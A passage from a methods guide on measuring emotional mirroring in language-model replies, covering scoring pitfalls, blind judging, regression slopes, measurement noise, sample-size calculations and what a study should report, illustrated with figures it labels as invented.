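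Ratings also depend on who gives them. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 scales used by Kumar and colleagues. But on most of the scales that the people who had asked for support also rated, their ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'. Trained coders therefore seem better suited to deciding what a reply contains, while ordinary readers are reasonable judges of how it sounds.

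### When the reply repeats the user's words

A word list will score "You mentioned you're exhausted" as gloomy, although the model is only repeating what the user said. The error is largest in short replies.

Suppose a list rates words from −1 to +1 and gives "exhausted" −0.9 (all figures here are invented). A long reply has 20 rated words with an average of 0.10, and adding "exhausted" lowers the average to 0.05. In a short reply with four rated words and the same average, adding it lowers the average to −0.10. If the user's valence had fallen by 0.4, this one word would produce a slope of 0.5 in the short reply, even though the model's tone hadn't changed.

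This could easily distort a study of tiredness, since models may write shorter replies to tired users. Tools that count emotional words have a similar problem. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) divided such counts by the length of the text. This helps when comparing long texts with short ones, but it gives a single word repeated from the user's message more weight in a short reply.

To measure the error caused by replies repeating the user's words, the researcher can add "You mentioned you're exhausted" to fifty replies from the placebo arm and score them again. Any change in the score comes from the added sentence. LLM judges need the same check, and they should be told to rate how the assistant sounds rather than how the user feels.

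It also helps to score every reply a second time without the sentences that mention the user's state. If the slope remains, the tone of the rest of the reply must have changed. If it disappears, the result is less clear, because the removed sentences may have contained real mirroring, such as "Ugh, long night", as well as words borrowed from the user.

### Why the judge shouldn't know the arm

When a judge model sees "I'm exhausted" before a plain reply, the user's message may bias it towards rating the reply as subdued. The scores would then show mirroring that isn't in the replies. Human raters can make the same mistake.

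In Bardol's experiment, GPT-4 answered each question and rated its own answer within the same prompt. This is a weakness because the prompt's slanted wording could also affect the rating. Chetvergov and colleagues were more careful. Their human raters saw the subject and the answer, but not which model had written it or how the LLM judges had scored it. The LLM judges came from outside the group of models under test, so no model scored its own answers.

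In a mirroring test, the judge should see only the replies, with those from all arms mixed in random order. None of the requests asks for advice about sleep or wellbeing, so any such advice is unrequested, and the judge can identify it as caretaking without seeing the user's message. A judge scoring correctness needs to see the request, but not the sentence added to it.

Some replies will still reveal which arm they came from, for example by mentioning that the user is exhausted. When scoring tone, the researcher can replace such words with a neutral placeholder. The researcher can also ask the judge to guess each reply's arm after the scoring, and report how often it was right. If the judge usually guessed correctly, its expectations may have affected the scores.

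### Estimating the mirroring slope

Once every reply has a score, a regression can estimate the slope:

reply affect = constant + slope × user affect + task effect + error

The constant is the average tone of replies to a neutral user. The task effect accounts for requests that always get warmer or cooler replies, and the error covers everything else, including variation between replies to the same message.

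The invented figures below use a valence scale from −1 to +1, on which the neutral user scores 0 and the sad user −0.4.

| Request | Reply to neutral user | Reply to sad user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a formula | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Halve a recipe | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

The slope is −0.12 divided by −0.4, or 0.3, so the model shows damped mirroring. The constant is 0.30. The task effects are −0.10 for the formula and +0.10 for the recipe, because the recipe gets friendlier replies. If the sad users had asked only about recipes and the neutral users only about formulas, the average reply score would have been 0.20 for neutral users and 0.28 for sad users, making the slope negative.

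The neutral user here should be the one in the placebo arm, not the one who discloses nothing.

Sad and cheerful users also need separate slopes. Suppose a cheerful user with a valence of +0.4 gets a reply with a valence of 0.50. The slope is then 0.5 for cheerfulness and 0.3 for sadness. A single line fitted to all three points would have a slope of 0.4, which is wrong for both. Arousal also needs its own regression.

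Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) reported a slope of this kind in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*. They had 87 people each take turns writing a story with one of four models. When the valence of a person's turn rose by one unit, the valence of the model's next turn rose by 0.232 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.16 to 0.31). People followed the models less closely, with a slope of about 0.09.

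Their regression gave each story its own baseline, much as the task effect does here. This accounts for stories that are gloomy throughout, but not for a sad scene within a cheerful story, which a good co-author would continue sadly. The figure is therefore a useful example of the method but a poor guess at how an assistant would respond to a sad user who wants help with a spreadsheet. Still, a value of zero would indicate no mirroring, whereas the average cosine similarity in the companion-bot study would be positive even for a bot that ignored its users.

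### How noise flattens the slope

Random errors in the scores for the user's messages pull the slope towards zero. For example, some neutral messages will get gloomy scores. The model answers them in its usual tone, so gloomy messages seem to get ordinary replies more often than they do.

When the errors in the users' scores are simple random ones, the estimated slope will on average equal the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in those scores that is real. If the true slope is 0.5 and two thirds of the variation is real, the estimate will be about 0.33. Collecting more conversations won't fix this, because the same share of the variation will be noise.

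A controlled test largely avoids the problem because the researcher writes the users' messages and can have them rated beforehand. If twenty people rate each sentence, the average will contain little random error. In conversation logs, a classifier usually scores both the users' messages and the replies, and random errors in its scores for the users' messages are likely to make the slopes too low.

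Random errors in the reply scores make the slope less certain but don't flatten it. A judge that scores replies too close to the middle of the scale makes the slope look flatter than it is. If the judge registers only half of every change in tone, a true slope of 0.6 will look like 0.3. Human raters should therefore score a sample of users' messages and replies on the same scale, to check whether the judge understates the differences.

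### Comparing rates

Acknowledgement, caretaking and claims to share the user's state are measured as rates rather than slopes. Suppose a model advises rest in 38 of 200 replies to tired users and in 6 of 200 replies in the placebo arm (these figures are also invented). The rates are 19 percent and 3 percent, a difference of 16 percentage points.

If all 400 replies were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 22 points. They probably aren't, because the researcher sends each request several times. If the model advises rest once when a tired user asks about a long error log, it is likely to do so again when it gets the same message, so five replies to that message contain less information than five replies to different requests.

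The difference between the two rates is more informative than their ratio. Tired users would be "six times as likely" to get the advice even if the rates were 0.6 and 0.1 percent, a difference few users would notice.

### How many replies does the test need?

The number depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that the researcher wants to detect a rise from 5 to 15 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success if the rise is real (80 percent power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The standard formula for two rates is:

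replies per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The answer is about 138 independent replies per arm.

Sending the same request more than once raises the number of replies needed. If the researcher sends each request five times and replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.3, that number is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The test then needs about 304 replies per arm, which means 61 different requests.

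Repeating the same requests is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of them provides only as much information as about 3.3 independent replies, so 25 requests can provide the equivalent of at most about 83.

Using the same requests in both arms can reduce the number of replies needed. A request that tends to prompt advice to rest will do so in the placebo arm too, so much of its influence cancels out when the researcher compares the arms request by request. If all of this influence cancelled out, about 97 replies per arm from 20 requests would be enough. If only half did, the test would need about 200 replies from 40 requests.

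Complete cancellation is unlikely here, because the placebo rate is so low that requests can hardly differ in that arm, while they may differ a lot in the tired arm. The twenty or thirty requests suggested for the basic test are therefore enough for a pilot or a large effect, but forty to sixty would be safer for an effect of this size. A pilot can also be used to check whether the correlation is near 0.3.

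Testing whether tiredness matters more at 2 a.m. than at 10 a.m. takes even more replies, because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes roughly twice as many replies in each of the four groups, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about eight times as many.

### What to report

The report should include the results for every arm, even those that show no effect. Without the placebo results, for example, readers might attribute a rise in caretaking to the user's tiredness when any personal remark would have caused it.

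Each slope and difference needs a confidence interval that accounts for repeated requests. A slope of 0.1 shows that a model barely mirrors the user if the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, but not if it runs from −0.3 to 0.5.

Six comparisons between arms, seven outcomes and four models give 168 results to test. Even if nothing had any effect, about eight of them would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but with 168 tests the threshold would be so strict that the study might miss real effects.

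It is better to choose one or two main results before collecting any data, such as the slope for sadness and the rise in caretaking after "I'm exhausted". Testing two results on each of four models makes eight tests, with a significance threshold of about 0.6 percent for each. This stricter threshold raises the number of independent replies needed per arm from 138 to about 224, so the researcher has to plan for it from the start. The other results are still worth reporting as leads for another study.

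Results should be reported separately for each model, because an average may not describe any of them. Shin and colleagues found that distress made most of the models they tested less discouraging about risky plans, but not Claude Opus 4.8. Even models from the same family can differ. When Chetvergov and colleagues grouped models by how they expressed emotion, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were in different groups.

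Readers also need to see some of the replies, and a random sample from each arm represents them more fairly than the most striking examples. A model that told one user three times to sleep may not have said this to any of the other 199. Publishing all the replies, with the judge's instructions and the human labels, would let other researchers rescore them with a better judge.
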